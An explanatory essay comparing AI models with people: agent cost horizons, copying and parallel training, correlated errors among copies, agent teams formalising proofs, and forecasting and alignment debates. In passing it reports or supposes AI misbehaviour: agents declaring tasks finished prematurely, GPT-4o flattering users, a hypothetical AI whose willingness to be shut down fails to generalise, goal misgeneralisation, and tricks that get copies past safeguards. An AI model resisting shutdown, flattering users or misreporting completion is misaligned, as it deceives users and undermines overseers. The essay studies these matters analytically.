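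METR first estimated how much it costs for people to reduce the training time. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together cut the training time by 9.8 percent. From this and other evidence, METR settled on 16 hours of work for each 1 percent reduction, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on the March 2026 record.

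GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. At its horizon of $3,300, Opus 4.8 had achieved a speed-up of about 1.3 percent, as much as people would have achieved for the same money, and beyond that amount people would have achieved more.

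After an agent has produced a good result for $3,300, paying for a second run doesn't produce another. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so with further spending they mostly repeat what they have already tried. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he thought about 70 percent of their ideas were good enough to accept.

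The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need $1,000 for a 1 percent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But it expects that cheaper experiments would not have made the final speed-up much larger.

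The point at which people overtake agents seems to have moved from under eight hours of expert work in RE-Bench to about 22 hours, which is what $3,300 buys at METR's rate. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough. It is also dated, because METR ran the study before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released. At some point agents may give better returns than people at every budget. The expenditure horizon would then no longer exist, and AI research would be automated by many definitions.

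### Which human limits return in another form

AI models don't tire as humans do. An instance that starts with a fresh context checks the ten-thousandth record as carefully as the first, which no volunteer at Mackworth's clock could have done. Their performance shows no sign of boredom either, but agents do stop early. METR's software had to prompt them to continue because they often declared a task finished before they had tried very hard. This is probably due to their training rather than boredom, and a reminder is usually enough to make them continue.

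Agents can work through evenings and weekends, which makes it easy to overestimate what they produce. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its researchers do. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that the figure counts running time in eight-hour units. An agent that runs all night therefore adds the same amount to the total whether it reaches a dead end or makes a discovery.

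Those hours also cost money. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, about 19 times what a researcher would earn for eight hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Agents don't tire as people do, so how long they run depends on whether another hour is worth its price.

Human fatigue still matters wherever a person has to check the results. At the speeds above, a person would need more than 14 hours to read everything an agent writes in one hour. As agents improve, their mistakes also become rarer, so checking their work becomes more like watching Mackworth's clock.

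## Copying a trained model

When one agent cannot finish the work overnight, an operator can start a thousand from the same file of weights. A law firm can hire more lawyers, but each must have spent years learning the law, and none will know everything the firm's best lawyer knows.

### Why people have to teach

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, bases much of his view of AI on this difference. He calls digital computation "immortal", because any suitable machine can run the same model as long as someone has kept the weights. He calls the brain's computation "mortal", because what a brain learns depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and dies with them. Mortal computation needs very little power, whereas digital chips use a lot of energy and must be made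 very precisely.

In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that even a full list of the connection strengths in another person's brain would be useless to him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. People therefore have to teach each other what they know. The teacher says or does something, and the pupil's brain changes until the pupil can do something similar.

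Developers sometimes train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. But to put the same model on another machine, they only need to copy a file. A model with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes.

### How copies learn together during training

Developers already use copies while a model is learning. In data-parallel training, they divide the chips into groups, load the same weights onto every group and repeat these steps:

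1. Each copy receives a different part of a batch of text.
2. Each copy predicts the tokens in its part and calculates the slope of its loss for every weight.
3. The chips exchange these slopes and average them.
4. Every copy uses the average to update its weights, so all the copies are identical again.

Suppose a weight is 0.500 in each of four copies, and the copies calculate slopes of 2, 4, −1 and 3. The average is 2, so with a step size of 0.001, the new weight is 0.498 in all four. The third copy's text alone would have raised the weight to 0.501, but the other three slopes outweigh that one. Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic" in an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

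Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one copy had read the whole batch, so the copies are more like one reader who can look at a thousand pages at once than a class of pupils sharing notes. Using many copies makes training faster. If 1,000 copies finish a training run in 100 days, a single copy would need about 274 years. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018) found that beyond a certain batch size, reading more text before each update hardly improves the update, so extra copies save little time.

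Averaging also works only if the copies stay similar. Brendan McMahan and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on different sets of handwritten digits and then averaged their weights. The averaged network did better than either original when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different ones. Two separately trained models are therefore much like two brains in that what they have learned is hard to merge directly, even though the models are digital.

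### A trillion numbers and a hundred bits

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people in conversation exchange perhaps 10 bits a second. Copies of a model with 10¹² weights exchange about 10¹² numbers at every update. At 16 bits each, that is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, equivalent to 160 billion sentences or about 50,000 years of conversation. Hinton told his interviewer that digital models are "billions of times" better than people at sharing information, but the figure in the abstract of his 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol is "millions of times".

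All these ratios measure how much data the copies send, which is far more than they learn. Since the copies have identical weights before each update, one copy's slopes can't contain more new information about the world than the text it has just read. If that text was 10,000 tokens with about 4 bits of information each, the limit is 40,000 bits, or 400 sentences. Yujun Lin and colleagues (2018) also found that most of the data is unnecessary when they reduced it by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate.

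By sending the others its gradients, a copy spares them the work of learning from its text, although the text would be a much smaller file. People cannot do this for one another. A physicist can email a colleague a textbook, but the colleague still has to study it for months.

### What running copies do not share

At a conference in 2023, Hinton said that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He was describing copies that train together and average their updates. Released chatbots normally have fixed weights, so they have no updates to average, and one chatbot does not learn what another finds out in use.

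Suppose an instance working for one customer finds that a supplier's price list is wrong. An instance that later starts work for another customer will not have this information unless someone writes it down where that instance can read it, or the developer trains the model on a record of the first instance's work.

A developer could keep training the released copies of a model and average their updates, as Hinton imagines. It would then have to keep one customer's secrets from reaching another, in addition to handling the problems of forgetting and testing that discourage any updates after release.

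### From one training run to 350,000 instances

The chips that trained a model can run a great many instances of it. Take a model with 10¹¹ active weights, meaning the weights that take part in processing each token, and suppose that its developer trains it on 10¹⁴ tokens in 100 days. Running the model costs about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about 6, because calculating the slopes takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. This gives:

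- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- speed of the chips: 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds = 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- one instance at 100 tokens a second: 2 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second
- number of instances: (6.9 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = about 350,000

If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this takes about 17,000 chips, or about 20 instances per chip. In practice, a group of chips holds one set of weights and processes many conversations at once, so an "instance" is a separate stream of text rather than a separate machine.

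The number of instances that the training chips can run does not depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much computation for each token, but its developer also needs ten times as many chips to train it in 100 days. The number of instances is three times the number of training tokens, divided by the training time in seconds and by the speed of each instance in tokens per second.

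The calculation optimistically assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it. A model writes each reply one token at a time, and chips can spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Long contexts also add work that the calculation leaves out. If the chips were a fifth as efficient at running the model as at training it, they could run 70,000 instances.

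Even 70,000 is a large workforce to get from training one model. All 350,000 instances together would write about 26 million words a second, as many as 10 million people would speak if they talked without a break. This compares only the amount of text, since much of what a model writes is intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read.

### Why doubling the chips can quadruple the output

A company can spend far more on training a model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every copy of the model benefits from the same training run. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that more chips let such a company run more copies and also train a better model, which makes every copy more productive. A human workforce can also adopt better methods, but nobody can copy its workers.

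Their derivation uses a function f(T, I), the amount of useful work a model does if its developer spends T operations on training it and I operations on running it. They make two assumptions:

- **Twice the copies do twice the work.** For a given model, output is proportional to I. In symbols, f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the model's output per operation.
- **Computation in use can replace training.** If the developer divides the training by x, output stays the same as long as the operator multiplies the computation in use by xᶜ. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

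Computation in use can replace some training because a less-trained model can sometimes match a better one by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and selecting the best. The exponent c determines how much extra computation this takes. If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much computation in use to match the better one.

The formula holds for any x, so we can choose x = T:

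f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ) = g(1) × I × Tᶜ

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ. Doubling both kinds of computation multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, which is 4 if c is 1, about 2.8 if c is 0.5, and 2 if c is 0, meaning better training makes no difference. Erdil and Besiroglu say earlier work suggests that c is about 1, with substantial uncertainty.

They also point out some limits. In practice, developers can trade computation in training for computation in use only over a few factors of ten. The gains must stop eventually, since no amount of training will let a model produce an original token with less than about one operation. And a company that produces four times as much output may have to lower its price.

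### When twice the copies do twice the work

The assumption that output is proportional to the number of copies is accurate when the jobs are separate and there are enough of them to occupy every copy. If 700,000 customers each want a letter translated, 700,000 copies will finish twice as many letters in an hour as 350,000 would, and the copies don't need to coordinate. One more copy would add nothing, because every letter would already have a translator.

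Copies that work on the same job run into other limits. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one. Coordination also takes effort. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations, giving both the same token budget. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the problem.

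An operator can avoid coordination by having every copy attempt the whole job and keeping the best result. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tried this on a set of programming problems with automatic tests. A single attempt solved 15.9 percent of the problems, and 250 attempts together solved 56 percent. If every attempt had a 15.9 percent chance on every problem, 20 attempts would have been enough to solve 97 percent, but all 250 attempts failed on 44 percent of the problems. GPT-5's repeated attempts at METR's long tasks showed the same pattern.

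How agents divide authority also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### Two proofs by teams of agents

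In the autumn of 2026, teams of agents wrote computer-checked versions of two of the most difficult proofs in mathematics. The proofs were already known, but writing a proof so that a program such as Lean can check it takes an enormous amount of work, because the program accepts no gaps.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community project to write a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished a Lean proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, and noted that Claude's proof followed a 1995 account rather than the modern one he was formalising.

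Running copies of a model do not automatically know what the others have learned. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

The second theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are those that mathematicians cannot break down further. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents through it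 in 24 days.

In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat project with a larger team and much less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the experiment.

| | Fermat, September | Fermat, November | Classification of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion | |
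| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 2 million | 43.1 million |
| Direction | A researcher and Prove2Me | One agent leading 999 helpers | Axiom's engineers and mathematicians |

The 1,000 agents finished about nine times as fast as the first team. The extra copies may not account for all of that speedup, because the agents also ran a newer model, began with 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had already proved, and received a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. They still used more agent-hours than the first team, unless that team had more than 108 agents. But they wrote only a third as many tokens, so the work may well have cost less. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, far fewer than a model can write, and presumably spent much of the run waiting for Lean or for something to do.

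For this run, the agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Each agent had its own virtual machine. When Anthropic put teams of 100 on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, storage or processing power ran out.

People contributed much to the classification project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and the agents began with a blueprint of the proof. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most serious in the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

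Both proofs are unusually well suited to a team of copies because mathematicians had already worked out the arguments, the work splits into thousands of separate statements, and Lean checks the proof of each one. Even if all the copies make the same mistake in a proof, Lean rejects it. But Lean cannot check whether a definition means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to check the definitions and the final statement.

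### Why a thousand opinions can be worth two

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people often check an important answer by getting a second opinion. This helps because two people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that n advisers each estimate a quantity, their estimates are equally good, and the correlation between the errors of any two advisers is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent advisers:

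n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers are worth | 1,000 advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the 990 additional advisers are almost worthless. Copies of one model share everything they learned in training, including mistakes. Their answers are still not perfectly correlated, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random and operators can give the copies different instructions.

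Taking a vote has a similar problem. If each of 101 copies independently has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has a 40 percent chance, that falls to about 2 percent. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a voting system's accuracy can rise and then fall as it collects more answers, because voting helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones.

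Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because examiners make some wrong options tempting, and students also choose the same ones. However, Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

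Different models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

Similarity between models also makes them less useful for checking each other's work. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If a company has one copy of a model review a contract that another copy drafted, the review will catch careless slips but may miss a misunderstanding of the law that both copies learned from the same text.

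### Schools, firms and science

People also pool what they learn. Schools take a few years to teach mathematics that took centuries to discover. Firms keep using procedures after the employees who worked them out have left, and scientists publish their results so that others don't have to repeat every experiment. It is therefore fairer to compare a thousand copies of a model with an organisation than with one person.

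Human organisations transfer knowledge slowly and lose some of it, but their members have had different lives. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on a website for outsiders to solve. People were more likely to submit a winning solution if the problem was further from their own field. These outsiders apparently brought methods that specialists had not thought to try.

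Sharing everything at once can even do harm. Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated groups of scientists deciding between two theories. Groups in which everyone saw every result agreed sooner than groups with fewer connections, but they settled on the worse theory more often, because a few unlucky results could make everyone abandon the better one. Sarah Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) later showed that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the theories are hard to tell apart. It could still happen to a thousand agents sharing one database if they all read the same note that an approach has failed.

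Developers can introduce some variety by withholding notes from some of the agents, assigning agents different approaches or combining models with different training. In the experiments with limited text, combining models with different weights improved the predictions, whereas averaging the predictions of identical copies would have changed nothing.

People are also less independent than this comparison may suggest. Doctors in one country learn from the same few textbooks, and scientific fields have fashions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification, and their published work still contained the problems that Axiom's agents exposed.

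### What "human-level" means for something copyable

An employer who knows that a new translator is competent also knows roughly how much he will get done, because there is only one of him and he works about eight hours a day. Knowing that a model translates at a human level isn't enough to estimate its output, because the operator might run ten instances or 350,000, depending on the price of chips.

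What the copies achieve together also depends on the task. An instance might have a one in a thousand chance of proving a certain kind of theorem, much lower than a good mathematician's. If the attempts are independent and the proof checker Lean verifies them, 350,000 attempts will produce about 350 correct proofs. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, 350,000 attempts may produce none. A model can therefore be below human level on every attempt and still outperform a university department. Copies of a model that equals a good professional can also fail at something a varied team of such professionals would manage, if the copies all lack the same idea.

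Some work will not go much faster however many copies of a model an operator runs. A thousand copies can design a drug trial in an afternoon, but the patients still need months to respond to the drug. Writing and illustration involve fewer such delays, which is why some judges in copyright cases have considered how many competing works a model could produce.

"Human-level" could instead describe all that a model's copies can do together. That would be closer to what most people want to know when they ask how AI will affect an industry, but benchmarks of a single instance don't measure it.

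### One flaw in every copy

Suppose that each of a thousand doctors independently has a 1 percent chance of believing something false and dangerous about a drug. On average, ten of them will believe it, and the number will almost certainly be between 2 and 20. Now suppose that a thousand copies of a model do the same work, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the model learned the false belief in training. The average is still ten, but either no copy has the belief or all thousand do.

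Hospitals often discover a doctor's mistake because a colleague would have acted differently. Copies of a model that share a false belief don't provide this check on one another. A weakness is also more useful to an attacker when there are many copies, because a trick that gets one to ignore its safeguards will probably work on the others. Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems notes that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results when many agents interact.

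But because the copies are identical, their flaws are also easier to find and repair. A tester who finds a false belief in one copy knows that all the others have it, whereas examining one doctor reveals little about other doctors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The update exposed the whole user base to the same fault, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Developers cannot withdraw a flawed open-weight model in this way, because each person who has downloaded the file keeps the flaw until they replace it.

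## Forecasts, safety arguments and court rulings that use the comparison

Forecasters, safety researchers and judges have all drawn conclusions by comparing AI models with people. Each argument works only if models resemble people in a particular respect, such as how fast they learn or where their values come from.

### Forecasts from how people learn

Models seem to need far more experience than people to learn a skill. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this as a sign that general AI is a long way off. Byrnes also thinks current programs lack a method that brains use, but he expects that method to make AI much cheaper to build, mainly because he thinks the brain does so little computation.

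Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gave general AI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little experience.
2. Current AI systems learn far more slowly than people.
3. More data and computation cannot make up for this.
4. Nobody knows how to build a system that learns as people do, and there is no particular reason to expect the discovery soon.

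For step 2, Bouchard uses AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. Bouchard says it needed 60,000 years of play against itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's published training details suggest about 13,300 years of play, which lowers the ratio to roughly 580, still a large gap.

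To support step 3, Bouchard cited Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would require a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard also argued that many skills leave few records to train on. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because their patients expect privacy. Finally, Bouchard claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field.

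That last claim is now false, because AI has solved the two big open problems in optimization. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how quickly the change came. In January its author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. A few months later, as AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that the prediction had failed, though on a closer look this was less clear.

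*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also from November 2025, lists six problems on which Bouchard claimed language models had made no progress, including generalization, data efficiency and continual learning. For generalization and data efficiency, the claim is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results, in which GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. The claim about continual learning has held up better.

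Step 1 is the premise that depends on people. Bouchard argues that when we say a person has a skill, we also mean that she can adapt when circumstances change. A StarCraft professional who loses five games to a bizarre new strategy will work out how to beat it. AlphaStar could not do this, and some top players suspected that its win rate stopped rising because its opponents had learned its habits.

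This definition of general intelligence is sensible, but it limits the conclusion, because a system could fail to meet it and still do a large share of the work people are paid for. Bouchard also needs to claim that most jobs change too fast for developers to train a model in advance. A comparison of learning speeds cannot establish that, because it is a claim about jobs.

Byrnes takes the brain as proof that there is a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm that language models don't have. In his view, the cortex begins with nearly random connections and learns by a fairly uniform method, and the genome is too small to describe a very complicated one. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He expects AI that uses such an algorithm to go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding people in about two years or less.

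His estimate that it could run on one gaming graphics card comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. There he takes the brain's computation as an upper limit on what a program would need, and adjusts Carlsmith's estimate of that computation downwards. He also argues that a brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card.

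The brain does show that fast learning is physically possible. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who rejects most arguments from evolution, accepts this one. In a reply to Mowshowitz, he argues that because brains need less data than GPT-4, there must be designs that use data much more efficiently. But the brain's example doesn't show when anyone will find such a design, just as people watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. It also doesn't show that the first machine to match the brain's learning will need as little data.

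Bouchard and Byrnes therefore agree that the comparison shows current programs lack something brains have. They disagree about how soon someone will find it, and nothing about how children learn can settle that. The price of experiments is more relevant. In 2025, a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the plausible range for a brain's computation over a human lifetime, cost around $200,000. Many research groups can afford to try new methods at that scale, which is some reason to expect a discovery sooner than Bouchard does.

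Patel accepts that models learn slowly but denies that this has to delay their use. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming competent, because she would be near retirement when she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the equivalent reading in months, and its developer can sell the result many times over. Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs $100 million, a thousand times as much as teaching a person. Over a billion uses, that comes to 10 cents each.

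This answer is stronger than either forecast because it doesn't require models to learn like people, but it does require a task to be common enough to repay the cost. Patel says that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to get around this limit by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve slow learning. Patel's argument depends on whether a slow learner can do that, a question Patel left for a later essay.

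Forecasters have responded more to what models can do than to how they learn. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) describes making a video about why experts expected general AI later than they had a year before, and says opinion was already shifting back when he published it. Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Agents had become much more useful in those two months, although the gap between models and children as learners had hardly changed.

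### Evolution as a warning

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and his main analogy is human evolution.

Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. It gave them drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which usually led to more offspring in their environment. It did not give them the goal of having as many descendants as possible, which they could not have understood. Humans later became able to understand that goal but didn't adopt it. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake, even as they became capable of things that evolution never selected for, such as landing on the Moon. If training an AI is like natural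 selection, developers may also produce drives that match their intentions only until the AI becomes much more capable.

Soares also gives a reason that does not involve apes. A capable system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because false beliefs lead to failed plans, so it is likely to get better at thinking in general. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, because a plan can succeed even when its goal is wrong. He imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being shut down, sees it behave well in every test and decides that alignment is easy. When the AI becomes much more capable, its skills carry over to new situations, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

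Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, he argues, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Human culture changed this by letting people pass on what they learned. Because brains learn so much faster than evolution, Pope estimates that culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survived them.

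On this account, the leap was sharp because almost everything that brains learned had previously been lost. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they spend most of their computation on training one large model rather than on starting billions of small learners and deleting each one. They do train each new model from scratch, but each run uses several times as much computation as the last, so reusing the earlier work would not save much. Pope therefore sees no untapped source of learning that could suddenly multiply progress a billionfold.

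Pope makes a similar point about goals. Each person learns throughout life from her own surroundings, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are more like two models with the same design and different training data, and it isn't surprising that they want different things. People often describe modern humans instead as a single system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. On Pope's view, the invention of condoms is no evidence that a single trained model will abandon its goals in new situations.

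He doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new data to improve themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to test in advance. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven technical advances. He expects none of the advances to make any of the methods useless, but he wants researchers to check.

The dispute is partly about probability. Suppose you start with a 20 percent estimate that powerful learners tend to leap ahead of their intended goals. If humans were certain to leap given such a tendency and had only a 1 percent chance without it, human history should raise your estimate to 96 percent. If culture would have caused the leap either way, your estimate should stay at 20 percent. Soares's argument depends on something like the first case, and Pope believes the second.

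In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects to Pope's standard of evidence. He thinks that being able to explain one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would exclude most arguments from past cases. He also argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their descendants, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so observing the opposite should worry us at least a little.

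Pope answers that such a world would overturn most of what he believes about learning, so it is hard to say what he would conclude about AI. He adds that an analogy depends on whether the same causes play the same role in both cases, not on the number of similarities, which is close to the test that Hesse and Bartha set. More learning steps lead to more progress in both evolution and AI training. In evolution, culture suddenly put to use a huge amount of learning that had previously gone to waste, but in AI development the same rule predicts only that the current trend will continue.

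Others dispute the biology. Many animals pass on what they have learned through imitation and parental teaching, so the bottleneck before human culture was only partial. If widening it was such an easy gain for evolution, it is odd that it took so long. Perhaps the leap came from the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete and spread, and which soon led to fire, language and trade. On that account, the leap looks more like an accidental discovery of something powerful than the removal of a bottleneck, and AI developers might make such a discovery too. Pope's defenders can reply that animal imitation passes on what to do but seldom why it works, so speech was still an enormous change.

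In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes thinks that Pope explains only a third of human progress. Progress requires people to pass on ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense and permanently discard the rest. Language models are good at passing on ideas, but in early 2025 Byrnes judged that public models could not do all three to any significant degree. A model that could do so would keep discovering new options for itself, and its developers could not have tested its goals against options nobody had thought of.

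AI has come much closer since then, at least in mathematics, where proof checkers can do the selecting. A released model still doesn't revise its weights when it finds a mistake, but teams of agents can build on one another's results in a shared database. The transition Byrnes worries about may therefore already be under way, though more gradually than "sharp" suggests.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and instead imagines a goddess called Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them a liking for sweet food, an aversion to pain and an interest in exploring. She tests them in Africa and finds that they behave as intended. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people who take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev resembles a programmer who chooses an AI's rewards,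 so the story avoids Pope's objection that developers don't train AI the way evolution shaped brains. But Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can keep up with what the AI is doing.

Human history is therefore weak evidence. If you are 80 percent confident that culture alone would have produced the leap, human history raises the estimate in the example above from 20 percent to only 24 percent. If you are 50 percent confident, the estimate rises to 33 percent.

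Soares's other reason, that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals, doesn't depend on evolution, and researchers can test it directly on AI systems. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided every obstacle skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end, as if reaching the coin were not its goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. The experiment is better evidence than people's use of condoms that the problem is real, and it suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they know what to vary.

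### Bringing up a model

If evolution is the wrong comparison, a single human life may be a better one. Most children grow up to care about other people without anyone programming them to, so perhaps developers could bring up a model in the same way. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, has compared her job to raising a child.

Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope made this case most carefully in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). People are the only general intelligences we know that reliably care about particular things in the world. A woman may care a great deal about her dog, but her genes cannot contain a description of that dog, or even of most of the ideas she uses to think about it. Some process must therefore turn crude inherited signals and ordinary experience into lasting concern for real things. Turner and Pope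 argue that alignment researchers should find out how that process works, since it has run billions of times and we can observe the results.

*The shard theory of human values* (2022), by Turner and Pope, proposes an explanation of how people come to have values. They assume that most of the brain starts out close to random, learns by predicting what it will sense, and repeats what has led to reward. When a baby happens to drink some juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the drink, so they are more likely to recur in similar situations. After many such episodes, the child tends to seek juice when it is nearby. Turner and Pope call this kind of tendency a shard. In their account, adult values are large collections of shards that compete and bargain, and none of them is a desire for reward as such. If they are right, developers might be able to produce the values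 they want in a model by choosing its rewards and experiences.

In a footnote to his essay on evolution, Pope says that learning within a lifetime is far more informative about AI than evolution is, though he doesn't think it is especially informative.

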